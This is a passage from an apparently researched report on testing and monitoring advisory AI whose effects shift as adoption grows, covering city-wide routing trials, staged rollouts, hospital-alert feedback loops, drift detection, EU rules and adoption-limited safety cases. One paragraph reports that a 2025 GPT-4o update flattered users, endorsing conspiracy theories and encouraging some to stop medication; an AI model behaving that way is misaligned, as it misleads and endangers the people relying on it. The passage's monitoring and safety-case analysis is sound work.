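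If the researchers had advised 30% of job seekers in every region, they would have reported a gain of around 9% and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the share of job seekers advised. The two-stage design revealed this dependence because it compared advised people across regions as well as advised and unadvised people within the same region. Finding the effect on everyone would also require comparing the average outcome for all job seekers, advised or not, between regions with high and low shares.

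The design assumes that regions are separate labour markets. If people from a region where a high share use the product also apply for jobs in neighbouring regions, the difference between regions will look too small. The design also requires many regions, and most developers of an advisory product cannot decide how many people in each region will use it. A job centre or a government can control this more easily than a company with competitors.

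### Switching a whole city on and off

If there are too few cities to compare, an experimenter can compare one city with itself at different times. In a switchback experiment, everyone in the city gets the new version in some periods and the old version in others. Because everyone has the same version at any moment, users of the new version have no simultaneous control group to affect.

The design depends on how quickly the effects of each version wear off. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) study a form of the design that switches many units separately, such as products in an online shop. Their main assumptions are that the units do not influence each other and that effects carry over for a known and limited number of periods. The analysis can then leave out any period that does not follow enough others with the same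 setting.

Excluding days still influenced by the other version can leave very little data. Suppose a coin flip decides each day which version a city gets, and each version's influence lasts for seven more days. A day is then usable only if the city had the same version on the previous seven days. That happens on one day in 128, so a six-month experiment would produce one or two usable days. Longer blocks, such as a month, would keep most of the days, but six months would contain only six blocks, and the weather or school holidays could easily account for any difference between the versions.

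Brennan and colleagues note that switchbacks require a lot of traffic for short periods, which makes them unattractive for a large recommender. They also carry a safety risk, because a harmful version reaches everyone in the city at once. If everyone used the app, the two-road tip would add half an hour to the average trip on each treatment day.

### Google's trial in ten cities

The largest published city-wide switchback for routing advice is the Google Maps experiment in ten US cities, which appeared in *Nature Cities* in 2026. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that the researchers selected about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city. On treatment days, the app treated these segments as slower than they were, so it preferred another route if one took about as long and used similar types of road; on control days, it gave its usual advice. Treatment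 and control days alternated for six months, and the change altered the recommended route on under 2% of trips.

| Measure | Median change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | About 2% faster |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | 0.5–1% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | About 0.35% faster |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | 0.5% faster |

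The affected segments include those that received the diverted traffic. Measuring only the targeted segments would have made the improvement in speed appear nearly six times as large.

An ordinary A/B test would probably have led the researchers to reject this change. The diverted drivers gained little, since their new route took about as long as the old one, while drivers in the control group would have benefited from the emptier road. The researchers instead switched the whole city and measured speeds on the roads, so they counted the benefit to everyone, including people who don't use Google Maps.

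The size of the trial also mattered. Six months of alternating days give roughly 90 treatment days and 90 control days per city. If average speeds vary by 2% from day to day for other reasons (an invented but plausible figure), the estimated difference in speed between treatment and control days has a standard error of about 0.3% in one city and 0.1% over ten. A gain of 0.35% would be hard to detect in a single city but clear in ten. The researchers pooled information across cities and hours in their statistical model for a similar reason.

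The trial is strong evidence that a company can measure how its advice affects other people on the road, and that small changes in routing can help. It is much weaker evidence about higher adoption, because it compares two versions of an app at the share of drivers the app already had, and the new version changed very few routes. In the two-road example, giving the tip to 2% of drivers also shortens the mean trip, by 1.3%, but giving it to everyone makes the mean trip 50% longer. Google's rule is less crude than the tip because it diverts drivers only when a comparable route exists. But it would take another experiment to find out whether such routes would stay comparable if 20% of trips were diverted, or if every navigation service diverted drivers at once.

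Experiments that alternate treatment and control days also miss slow adaptation. If traffic improves, some people may start driving at busier times, drive more often or move further from work. They would be responding to general road conditions rather than to whether it is a treatment day, so the extra traffic would appear on both kinds of day and cancel out when the two are compared.

Experience with new roads suggests that this response can be large. Streetsblog's *The science is clear more highways equals more traffic* (2017) reports a review by Ronald Milam and colleagues, who found that 1% more highway capacity increases traffic by up to 0.68% within one or two years and by 0.29–1.1% after about five years. Better routing differs from a new lane, and commuters are unlikely to notice a gain of 0.35%. A larger programme that freed up noticeable space on the roads might lose much of its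 benefit to added traffic, and a six-month trial would end too soon to show whether it did.

The published averages don't establish Arora and Kreidieh's conclusion that the gains benefit all road users, because speeds can rise overall while some streets get busier. In Atlanta, the trial moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Traffic on each of these roads rose only slightly, but the results don't show how this affected the people who live there.

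### Simulated adoption

Simulations such as those by Cornacchia and colleagues, and population tests of AI agents, can cover adoption shares that no company could try on real people. But their results depend on how the researchers assume people respond.

A developer can check a simulation against a real trial, but the check is informative only when adoption in the trial is high enough for rival assumptions to give clearly different predictions. In the two-road example, a simulation that ignored the extra crowding on road B would get the mean trip time wrong by only about 21 seconds in 66 minutes at 2% adoption. At full adoption, it would predict 44 minutes instead of 100.

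### Staged rollout and extrapolation

Many companies release a product in stages anyway, and the stages can serve as an experiment. The company gives the advice to a randomly chosen share of people, measures the average outcome for everyone, raises the share and measures again. It then fits a curve to these averages and extends the curve to 100%.

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) shows how to estimate the effect of wide adoption without knowing who influences whom. It assumes that the average outcome is a low-degree polynomial in the share treated. A polynomial of degree β needs β + 1 measurements, so a straight line needs two and a parabola needs three.

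In the two-road example, the mean trip time plotted against adoption is a parabola. The mean trip takes 66.4 minutes at 0% adoption, 60.1 at 25% and 63.6 at 50%. The parabola through these points gives exactly 100 minutes at full adoption, which nobody has tried. A/B tests at the same stages would not have revealed this rise in trip time.

Extending the curve also magnifies any error in the measurements. If each average in this example has a standard error of one minute, the estimate for full adoption has a standard error of about ten minutes. That is still good enough to show that the tip does serious harm. But if the company stops at 10% and measures at 0%, 5% and 10%, the standard error is about 440 minutes, and the estimate is useless. The paper *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) gives a general formula. If the rollout stops at share p,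 extrapolation multiplies the variance by

(β/p)^(2β)

For a parabola, this is 256 when the rollout reaches 50% and 160,000 when it reaches 10%. The same paper proposes first choosing a smaller group and extending the rollout to a much larger share of that group, while everyone else goes without. The curve then doesn't have to be projected as far. However, people in the group may still be affected by those outside it, so the paper combines the method with clusters.

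The developer also has to choose the degree of the curve, and the early stages may not show which is right. A straight line through just two measurements, at 0% and 10% adoption, predicts that full adoption will save 37 minutes. Traffic on real roads slows sharply as they approach capacity, so even a parabola that fits well in light traffic may miss the point at which a queue forms.

Each stage also takes place at a different time. If the school holidays start when adoption rises from 25% to 50%, traffic may ease for that reason alone. Keeping some cities at 25% for comparison helps separate the effect of the rollout from outside changes.

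Finally, each stage has to last long enough for people and businesses to respond. Kim and colleagues mention that drivers can take about two months to respond to a lasting incentive. At the competing German petrol stations, margins took about a year to start rising. A company that increased adoption every month would reach all its customers before an effect that slow appeared. Holding each of five stages for a year would take five years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

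## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

An effect that takes a year to develop, like the higher margins at competing German petrol stations, may appear only after the developer has finished its experiments. The developer has to keep measuring after release to find it. Many developers already track accuracy, but it can fall because the advice is helping people or rise because the advice is harming them. Hospital risk alerts are a well-studied example of both.

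### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days of going home, and 40 of them would do so without further help (all numbers invented). Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 80 of the 100, which halves those patients' risk, so only 24 patients return. The alert's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, has fallen from 40% to 24% because the 16 patients whom the appointments kept out of hospital now count as false alarms.

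This bias makes simple monitoring erratic. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a readmission alert that suddenly became less accurate and compared several ways of detecting the change. A method that ignored the doctors' responses was the fastest when the fault affected all patients, partly because the alert's apparent accuracy had already dropped on release. In other cases it could be one of the slowest.

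A developer can correct for treatment by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their level of risk, much as recommender developers give more weight to rarely shown films. But this works only if some flagged patients go without follow-up, and the more doctors trust the alert, the fewer such patients there are. Assigning treatment at random ensures that some patients get follow-up and some don't, but in the simulations it sped up detection only when the fault concerned patients who got follow-up. It slowed detection when the fault concerned patients who went without, because randomisation left fewer of them.

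Retraining on the biased data can make the model worse. When treatment saves a patient who showed signs of dying, the hospital's records link those signs to survival, and a model trained on many such records underestimates the danger. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients. In one run, staff saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing would score 0.5. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

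Successful treatment causes only part of these drops, because the simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and that 1% of those correctly rated as low-risk would die as a result. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients would die without the model (an invented figure). The model flags 72 of them, and staff save about four. The model also fails to flag about 400 patients who would have survived without it, and about four of these now die. The neglect therefore adds roughly as many misleading records as the successful treatment does.

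A model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A new model for predicting deaths also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using an alert for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries prevents some deaths. The death model's developer would probably see this as an outside change, although another developer's alert had caused it.

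The simulation used real patient data but assumed how staff would respond. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions staff act on, because without that record hospitals cannot tell patients the model helped from those it misjudged. Even with this record, removing the treated patients from the training data or marking them did not fully restore the model's performance.

### Harmful forecasts that stay accurate

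A pessimistic forecast can cause the outcome it predicts if doctors respond by withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, and this rules out people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then worsen, which seems to confirm the forecast. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

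In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. The table compares a version of their cancer example with a forecast that helps patients. Each example uses invented numbers for 200 patients, half in each risk group.

| | Cancer forecast | Heart-attack forecast |
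|---|---|---|
| Treatment before | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Nobody gets preventive drugs |
| Treatment after | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy | Only high-risk patients get drugs |
| Outcome before | 60% with slow-growing and 40% with fast-growing tumours survive six months | 10% of low-risk and 40% of high-risk patients have a heart attack |
| Outcome after | 60% and 20% survive | 10% and 20% have a heart attack |
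| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |
| Effect | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer heart attacks |

The hospital in the first example reserves radiotherapy for patients likely to live long enough to justify the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who would benefit most. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, which makes survival easier to predict and raises the model's AUC. The heart-attack forecast narrows the gap between high-risk and low-risk patients, so its AUC falls. A hospital that judged the models by AUC would therefore keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the heart-attack model.

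Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a forecast of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after release has had no useful effect on treatment. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only for patients for whom the change made no difference.

Their proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone alike. In that case, a hospital can use the old policy and the change in AUC to work out whether the model did harm. In general, they recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This removes the bias from other changes over time, but patients still affect each other if they compete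 for the same ECMO machines.

### Signals of induced shift

In addition to the model's errors, a developer can track how people act on the advice and what happens to those people. The table lists six measures that could reveal an induced shift.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it could catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption share per resource | Decisions that follow the advice, divided by all decisions about that road, product or asset | Growth beyond the level the developer tested | Leaves out users of other services, and counts people who would have made the same choice anyway |
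| Concentration of outcomes | Sum of the squared shares of traffic, sales or views | Crowding onto a few options | Rises for harmless reasons, such as one option being better |
| Correlation between users' actions | Day-to-day variance of the total, compared with its variance if users acted independently | Many users buying, selling or switching together | Also rises when everyone reacts to the same news |
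| Oscillation | Correlation between one period's share and the next | Users overreacting to recent data | Misses a jam that stays in one place, or swings faster than the measurements |
| Outcomes for non-users | Travel times, rents or emergency response times for people without the advice | Externalities | The developer often lacks the data, and averages can hide local harm |
| Comparison with a group kept off the system | Average outcome for users minus that for the group | The effect on each user, separated from outside changes | The group shares roads or markets with users |

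Monitoring needs to measure adoption separately for each resource, because an average can hide the places where adoption is highest. An app with 5% of a city's drivers might account for 300 of the 500 cars on one side street during a detour. The share of drivers who follow the app's advice also overstates its influence, since some of them would have taken that route anyway. In the two-road example, half of all drivers may follow the tip to take road B, but only 35% of all drivers have changed roads because of it.

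Tests for concentration and oscillation detect different failures. When the app in that example recommended whichever road had been faster the day before, B's share of traffic alternated between 65% and 15%. The correlation between consecutive days would be −1, the strongest possible sign of oscillation, yet any two-day average would be 40%. The AI agents that received the warning crowded onto one road and stayed there. A test for oscillation would have missed this, but the sum of squared shares, which measures concentration, would have been about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

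Correlation between users can be too weak to notice in any pair and still make their total much more variable. Suppose 1,000 users of a trading app each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the number of sales has a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the actual standard deviation is 30, the variance is ten times as large as it would be under independence. By the same algebra as for correlated errors, this implies an average correlation between users of only 0.009. To find out whether the app is responsible, the developer would have to compare its users with similar traders who don't have it.

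The average outcome for non-users can improve while some of them end up worse off. In the two-road example, drivers who had always used B lost time even at the best adoption share. A developer would find this only by reporting results separately for each road's regular drivers. Much of the relevant data also belongs to people other than the developer. In Leonia, the police knew how slowly they reached calls, but the app companies presumably did not.

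A comparison group that shares the roads with users has the same weakness as the control group in an A/B test. Keeping a whole city off the app would avoid this, but few companies would agree to do that for years. If the advice is helpful, people in that city would also miss out on it.

### How long a small harm stays hidden

A small harm that affects everyone may take months to detect, even with good measurement. Suppose the average trip in a city takes 30 minutes, and the daily average varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 minutes because of weather, accidents and events (all numbers invented). An app's growth then adds 1%, or 18 seconds, to every trip. This is only a quarter of the standard deviation, so no single day looks unusual. If the city has 400,000 drivers who each make one trip a day, together they lose 2,000 hours a day.

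A standard way to detect this is a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until they become conclusive. Feng and colleagues used variants of it for the hospital alert. Here the developer keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's average trip − 30.15)

The 30.15 is the normal trip time plus half the harm the chart should detect. While trips are normal, the total, S, usually drifts down towards zero. Once trips are 18 seconds longer, S tends to grow by 0.15 a day. If the alarm goes off when S reaches 16, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every three years and an average delay of 85 days before the chart detects the harm. By then the city's drivers have lost about 170,000 hours.

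| Situation | Average days until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Trips 5% longer | 12 |
| Trips 1% longer | 85 |
| Trips 1% longer, compared each day with a similar city that lacks the app | 45 |
| Trips 0.35% longer | 280 |

The last two rows use charts retuned to give the same rate of false alarms. Comparing with a second city helps because it removes variation caused by events that affect both places, such as a storm. The example assumes that the two cities' daily averages have a correlation of 0.8. The harm in the last row is about the same size as the speed gain in Google's ten-city trial.

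These delays are optimistic. They assume that each day's variation is independent of the day before, but a week of snow or a school holiday affects several days in a row. They also assume that the harm appears all at once. If it grew evenly over a year, it would add only 1.5 seconds to the average trip each month, and a developer who compared each month with the previous one would probably never notice it. The developer therefore has to compare each month with a fixed baseline from before the app's growth, correcting for outside changes. Even then, an alarm would not show whether the app caused the longer trips.

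### Finding the cause of a change

Drift is a change in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. Software that detects drift usually does not identify its cause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests that compare data from before and after release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a method that raises an alarm only if the model's error has risen too far above its original level. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but it would not flag the cancer forecast above, which became more accurate as more patients died.

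*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which draws on seven sessions with practitioners, reports that developers find drift easy to detect but hard to interpret. Many practitioners struggled to distinguish technical failures from harmless changes and asked experts in the field to explain what had happened. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests mapping a system's components and dependencies, then asking which of them introduced the change and whether a natural change outside the system could explain it. An induced shift is hard to classify this way because the software causes it, but it happens outside the software. If engineers find no bug and notice that drivers' habits have changed, they may wrongly record the change as natural.

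Statistical analysis can narrow the search by showing which inputs have changed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examines a risk score used across the US health system for veterans. The researchers looked for inputs whose standardised difference between the first and last year was at least 0.1. For a diagnosis that 20% of patients had at first, a rise to just over 24% would meet this threshold. They then retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected and measured how much drift remained. This analysis can locate the change but can't show whether using the score contributed to it.

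*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes methods that reproduce changes on reference data to see how those changes affect a model. These methods can expose a faulty data source, but old data cannot show how people would have reacted to different advice.

A developer can test whether advice causes a change by deliberately varying the advice and checking whether the data change with it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. Suppose a lender approves all applicants from one income band and rejects all those from another, then swaps the bands at fixed intervals. If applications from a band increase whenever the lender approves it, the decisions are influencing who applies. An outside change, such as a recession, would not usually follow the same schedule.

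The test worked well in simulations where the model's influence was strong, and it usually ignored outside changes. Two ordinary drift detectors did worse. One detected drift caused by the model in most cases but could not distinguish it from other drift. The other, which is designed to detect rising error, missed it in every case because the model's predictions were not getting worse.

The test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without any influence, although the threshold should have kept them to about 1%. All the data were synthetic or had an artificial influence added. The test also failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. Its largest drawback is that it requires deliberately wrong decisions, which would be unacceptable for a hospital alert.

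Gower-Winter and colleagues found that the model's influence was hard to detect once it had been in use long enough for the data to stop changing. A developer who starts monitoring after the rollout might therefore see no drift and conclude that the product has had no effect.

For navigation, smaller variations may be enough. If half of all drivers in the two-road example follow the tip, the app could give it to 45% of drivers on some days and 55% on others, choosing the days at random. Trips would average 62.1 minutes on the 45% days and 65.5 minutes on the 55% days. This difference of 3.4 minutes would show that the tip already reaches too many people. If daily averages vary by two minutes for other reasons, 30 days of each kind would be enough to measure the difference to within about a minute. Like Google's trial, this would still miss effects that build up over months.

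### Reports from the people affected

Some harms are easier to learn about from the people they affect. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it excessively agreeable. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, but withdrew the update about a week later after many users complained online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the complaints worked because the problem was widespread and made entertaining posts. A harm that affects a small group, or is dull to describe, might not attract the same attention.

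Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator looks for patterns as reports accumulate and acts if they meet certain conditions. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator. The US vaccine reporting system already works this way. Officials compare how often people report an adverse event with how often it normally occurs, and investigate vaccines for which reports are unusually common. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect separate news events, which rarely contain enough detail about one system to reveal a pattern.

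Reports from the people affected could reveal problems that averages miss. Residents of Leonia who could not leave their driveways had a serious problem, but it barely affected regional travel times. Reports would not reveal the delay in the previous example, though, because nobody complains about a trip that takes 18 seconds longer.

Harm from an induced shift is also generally harder to trace to a product than harm from a vaccine. A patient usually knows which vaccine they received, but a resident in a traffic jam can't tell which app sent the cars, or whether any app did. The scheme would have to accept reports about a place or market instead of a product, and someone would have to match them with the apps' records. Complaint counts would also have to be adjusted for the number of users, because a product with ten times as many users may receive ten times as many complaints without having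 become any worse. For harm to non-users, the count should be compared with the number of people who live or work nearby.

### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, connects monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if a safety case claims that a vehicle keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, an indicator could be how often it comes too close.

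The hypothetical navigation app's safety case assumes that the detour roads will be about as empty after release as they were in the trial. A suitable indicator would be the share of each detour road's hourly capacity that app users take up, with a threshold of, say, 10%. This could give a warning while average trip times are still improving. Ordinary business measures, such as the time users save, would not test the assumption. The standard was not written for advisory AI, so the developer would have to choose the indicators and justify the thresholds from experiments or simulations.

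Even a well-chosen indicator fails if it leaves out other companies' users, since five apps could each stay below the 10% limit while their users together fill 40% of a road. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single product. An application may combine one company's model, another's hosting and a third's safety filter, and each company typically sees only the part it manages.

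The information needed to measure the combined adoption share is often split among several organisations. A model provider may know how many requests it receives but not which road or stock they concern. An app's developer knows what it recommended but not what its competitors did. The road authority can count every car but does not know why each driver chose that route. The organisations would have to pool their data, which competing companies may be reluctant to do. When the advice is about prices, sharing the wrong data could itself reduce competition.

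### Legal and supervisory requirements

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires monitoring after release for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Chapter IX, a provider must collect and review experience from use to find out whether it needs to take corrective or preventive action. Its monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation. The Act also calls for analysis of the system's interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Providers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

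Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The second group probably includes many hospital alerts. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

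The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring, recruitment software and safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. A consumer navigation app or a film recommender would probably fall outside these categories, however many people used it, because the list depends mainly on a system's purpose. Monitoring adoption would then be voluntary under this law.

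The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, takes size into account. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from recommender systems, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The risks it names include threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of minors. The law covers Google Maps but does not name traffic congestion as a risk.

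Since October 2025, vetted independent researchers have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study systemic risks. This could let them measure concentration or the effects of a ranking change without relying on the company's own analysis. The platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling, but the people who choose it make a poor comparison group for the same reason as users who preferred the chronological feed on X.

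In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, proposed indicators for monitoring AI. They cover how widely financial firms use AI and the weaknesses this could create, such as dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked consistent data and definitions. A survey can show that many banks buy models from the same company. To find out whether this makes those banks trade alike, a supervisor would need records of individual trades that identify the model behind each decision.

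## How to write the safety case when adoption changes the environment

A supervisor with such records could count the banks that act on one model's advice, but would still need to know how many is too many. The developer of an advisory system should set that limit in the safety case, before release, because once the product is popular, the developer has a strong incentive to decide that any limit it has reached was too cautious.

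### Adoption-limited claims

An adoption-limited claim holds only while the adoption share stays within a stated range. To build a safety case from such claims, the developer has to change the usual argument in five ways:

1. Put the range in the operating context. "The tip is safe on these two roads" becomes "the tip is safe while at most 25% of drivers on these two roads follow it". The share has to include everyone who follows the same advice, whichever service gave it.
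2. Add claims about people who don't use the product, and about the road, market or stock they share with users. Without these claims, data from satisfied users could support the entire case.
3. List as a defeater each way in which growth could undo a claim. Examples are crowding, overshooting after retraining, forecasts that make themselves come true, copies of a model that all choose alike, and slow changes in habits or prices. For the sepsis dosing system, a sentence might be enough to rebut most of these.
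4. Match the evidence to the range. A trial with 2% of drivers supports claims about 2%, and a simulation of 60% is weaker support for claims about 60% than a measurement would be.
5. Attach triggers. A trigger is a monitored value, fixed in advance, at which a stated response must follow.

### A safety case for the two-road tip

The app in the two-road example shortens the average trip from 66.4 minutes to 60 when 2/7 of drivers follow its tip to take road B, but the saving has disappeared by 4/7. The top claim of a small safety case for this service could be:

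*On weekday mornings, while at most 25% of drivers follow the tip, it shortens the average trip and costs no group of drivers more than 15 minutes.*

The operating context is ordinary weather, both roads open, and 70% of drivers taking road A out of habit. Four subclaims support the top claim (the trials and limits are invented).

| Subclaim | Expected at 25% adoption | Evidence | Possible defeater |
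|---|---|---|---|
| Users arrive sooner on B than they would on A | 58 minutes on B, 62 on A | Times on both roads during the rollout | So many drivers follow the tip that B becomes slower |
| The average trip is shorter than without the tip | 60.1 minutes instead of 66.4 | All drivers' trips on days with and without the tip | Drivers change their usual road |
| Regular B drivers lose at most 15 minutes | They lose 14 | Times on B with and without the tip | B has a bottleneck that the rollout did not reach |
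| The developer can keep the share at or below 25% | – | A drill that cut the share from 15% to 10% | Other apps give the same tip |

During the rollout, the developer gave the tip to 5%, 15% and then 25% of drivers, chosen at random. Each stage lasted two months and included randomly chosen days without the tip. The developer has only simulated shares above 25%, so the safety case makes no claim about them.

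A limit just below 4/7 (57%) would also keep the average trip shorter than it was without the tip, but above 2/7 (29%) the tip is wrong for the people who follow it. The break-even point of 57% also depends on habits that the developer doesn't control. It would fall to 33% if 60% of drivers took A out of habit instead of 70%. A limit of 25% is below both break-even points and adds only about six seconds to the average trip compared with the best possible share.

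The allowance for regular B drivers matters more than the average. If the city let them lose only five minutes, the limit would have to be about 9%, and the average trip would take 63 minutes. Traffic data can't determine which allowance is right. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) points out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and deciding what to accept requires value judgements.

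The first trigger is a weekly reading of 20% adoption. The response is to hold the share at 20% by choosing at random each morning which users receive the tip and giving the others no advice. Suppose the reading can be two percentage points too low, adoption grows by at most one point a week, and the response takes two weeks to work. The true share could then be almost 23% when the reading first reaches 20%, and almost 25% by the time the response takes effect.

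A second trigger protects against errors in counting users, including users of other apps. At 25% adoption, A should be four minutes slower than B. If the average gap over a week falls below four minutes, the app halves the number of users who get the tip. If the gap has not recovered a week later, the app withdraws the tip and the developer has to write a new safety case.

### One way the argument could still fail

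Both triggers use averages over the whole morning. Suppose traffic is equally heavy in each of four half-hours, but most of the app's users start work at nine. The share of drivers who follow the tip is 60% in one half-hour, 10% in another and 5% in the remaining two. The average is 20%, as planned. Averaged over the morning, B takes 55.2 minutes and A takes 64.8, the same as if users' trips were spread evenly. The second trigger therefore does not fire, and the first response appears to be working.

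In the busiest half-hour, however, B takes 77.6 minutes and A takes 42.4, assuming queues don't carry over between half-hours. The average trip in that half-hour takes 67.7 minutes, longer than without the tip. Regular B drivers lose 34 minutes, more than twice their allowance.

The rollout would not have revealed this problem, because drivers chosen at random travel at all times of the morning, while people who choose to install an app may have similar schedules. Measuring each half-hour separately would reveal it. The measurements in the original case were all correct, but the case used whole-morning averages to support a claim about every group of drivers.

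### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case with triggers has to change after release, and safety engineers call this kind a dynamic safety case. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the idea in 2015 in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. The aim is to keep checking, throughout a system's life, whether the argument for its safety still holds.

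Habli's later slides on the idea, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, divide the work into four activities. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor variables that correspond to them, analyse whether the readings still support the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument. Software can automate some of this. In one example, if traffic density reaches a set limit, a rule removes the parts of the argument that depended on lower density. Another rule gives an engineer an urgent task to re-examine the evidence when confidence in a claim drops too far.

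The first rule would work well for the two-road tip. If adoption passed 25%, software would remove the rollout data from the argument, and the top claim would have no support until the developer had tested the tip at a higher adoption rate.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines the indicators for such a case more precisely, giving each a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events to measure over. For an aircraft that taxis autonomously, an indicator could be at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. For the tip, the metric is the share of drivers who follow it, the threshold is 20% and the exposure is one week of mornings.

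Denney and Pai want to detect "practical drift", in which a system seems to operate safely while its safety margins gradually shrink. For example, an airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line in clear weather to get more of them through. If no accident follows, the looser rule comes to seem safe, and the airport may relax something else. Growing adoption can have the same effect without anyone relaxing a rule. Denney and Pai say that earlier methods could show which part of an argument had become invalid but not how much the risk had changed, so the two connect the indicators to a model of the risk. In the two-road example, the formula for the mean trip serves as that model.

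*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) mentions a traditional objection that an argument that needs updating after release must have been invalid to begin with. The objection is fair if the original case claimed that the tip was safe at any adoption share. It does not apply to a claim that the tip was safe only up to 25% adoption, because that claim remains true after adoption passes 25%, although it no longer covers the service. The objection applies again if the developer raises the limit without new evidence each time adoption reaches it.

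Automatic updating has a particular weakness for advisory AI, because safe operation at low adoption doesn't show that the advice will be safe at high adoption. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains a more recent method by Denney and colleagues, which uses counts of events in operation to update the estimated probabilities of harm. A hundred good mornings at 5% adoption should raise confidence that the tip is safe at 5%, but not that it will be safe at 60%, so the developer would have to keep separate counts for each range of adoption. There is also little experience to draw on. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

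### What to do when a trigger fires

The simplest response is to cap the number of people who get the advice. A cap loses very little of the benefit in the two-road example, but in simulated Milan, the emissions savings from Google Maps kept growing up to full adoption, so a cap would give up part of them. The right cap may therefore differ from city to city. Users who no longer get the tip may also install a rival app that still gives it, and the developer would then lose customers without reducing traffic on road B.

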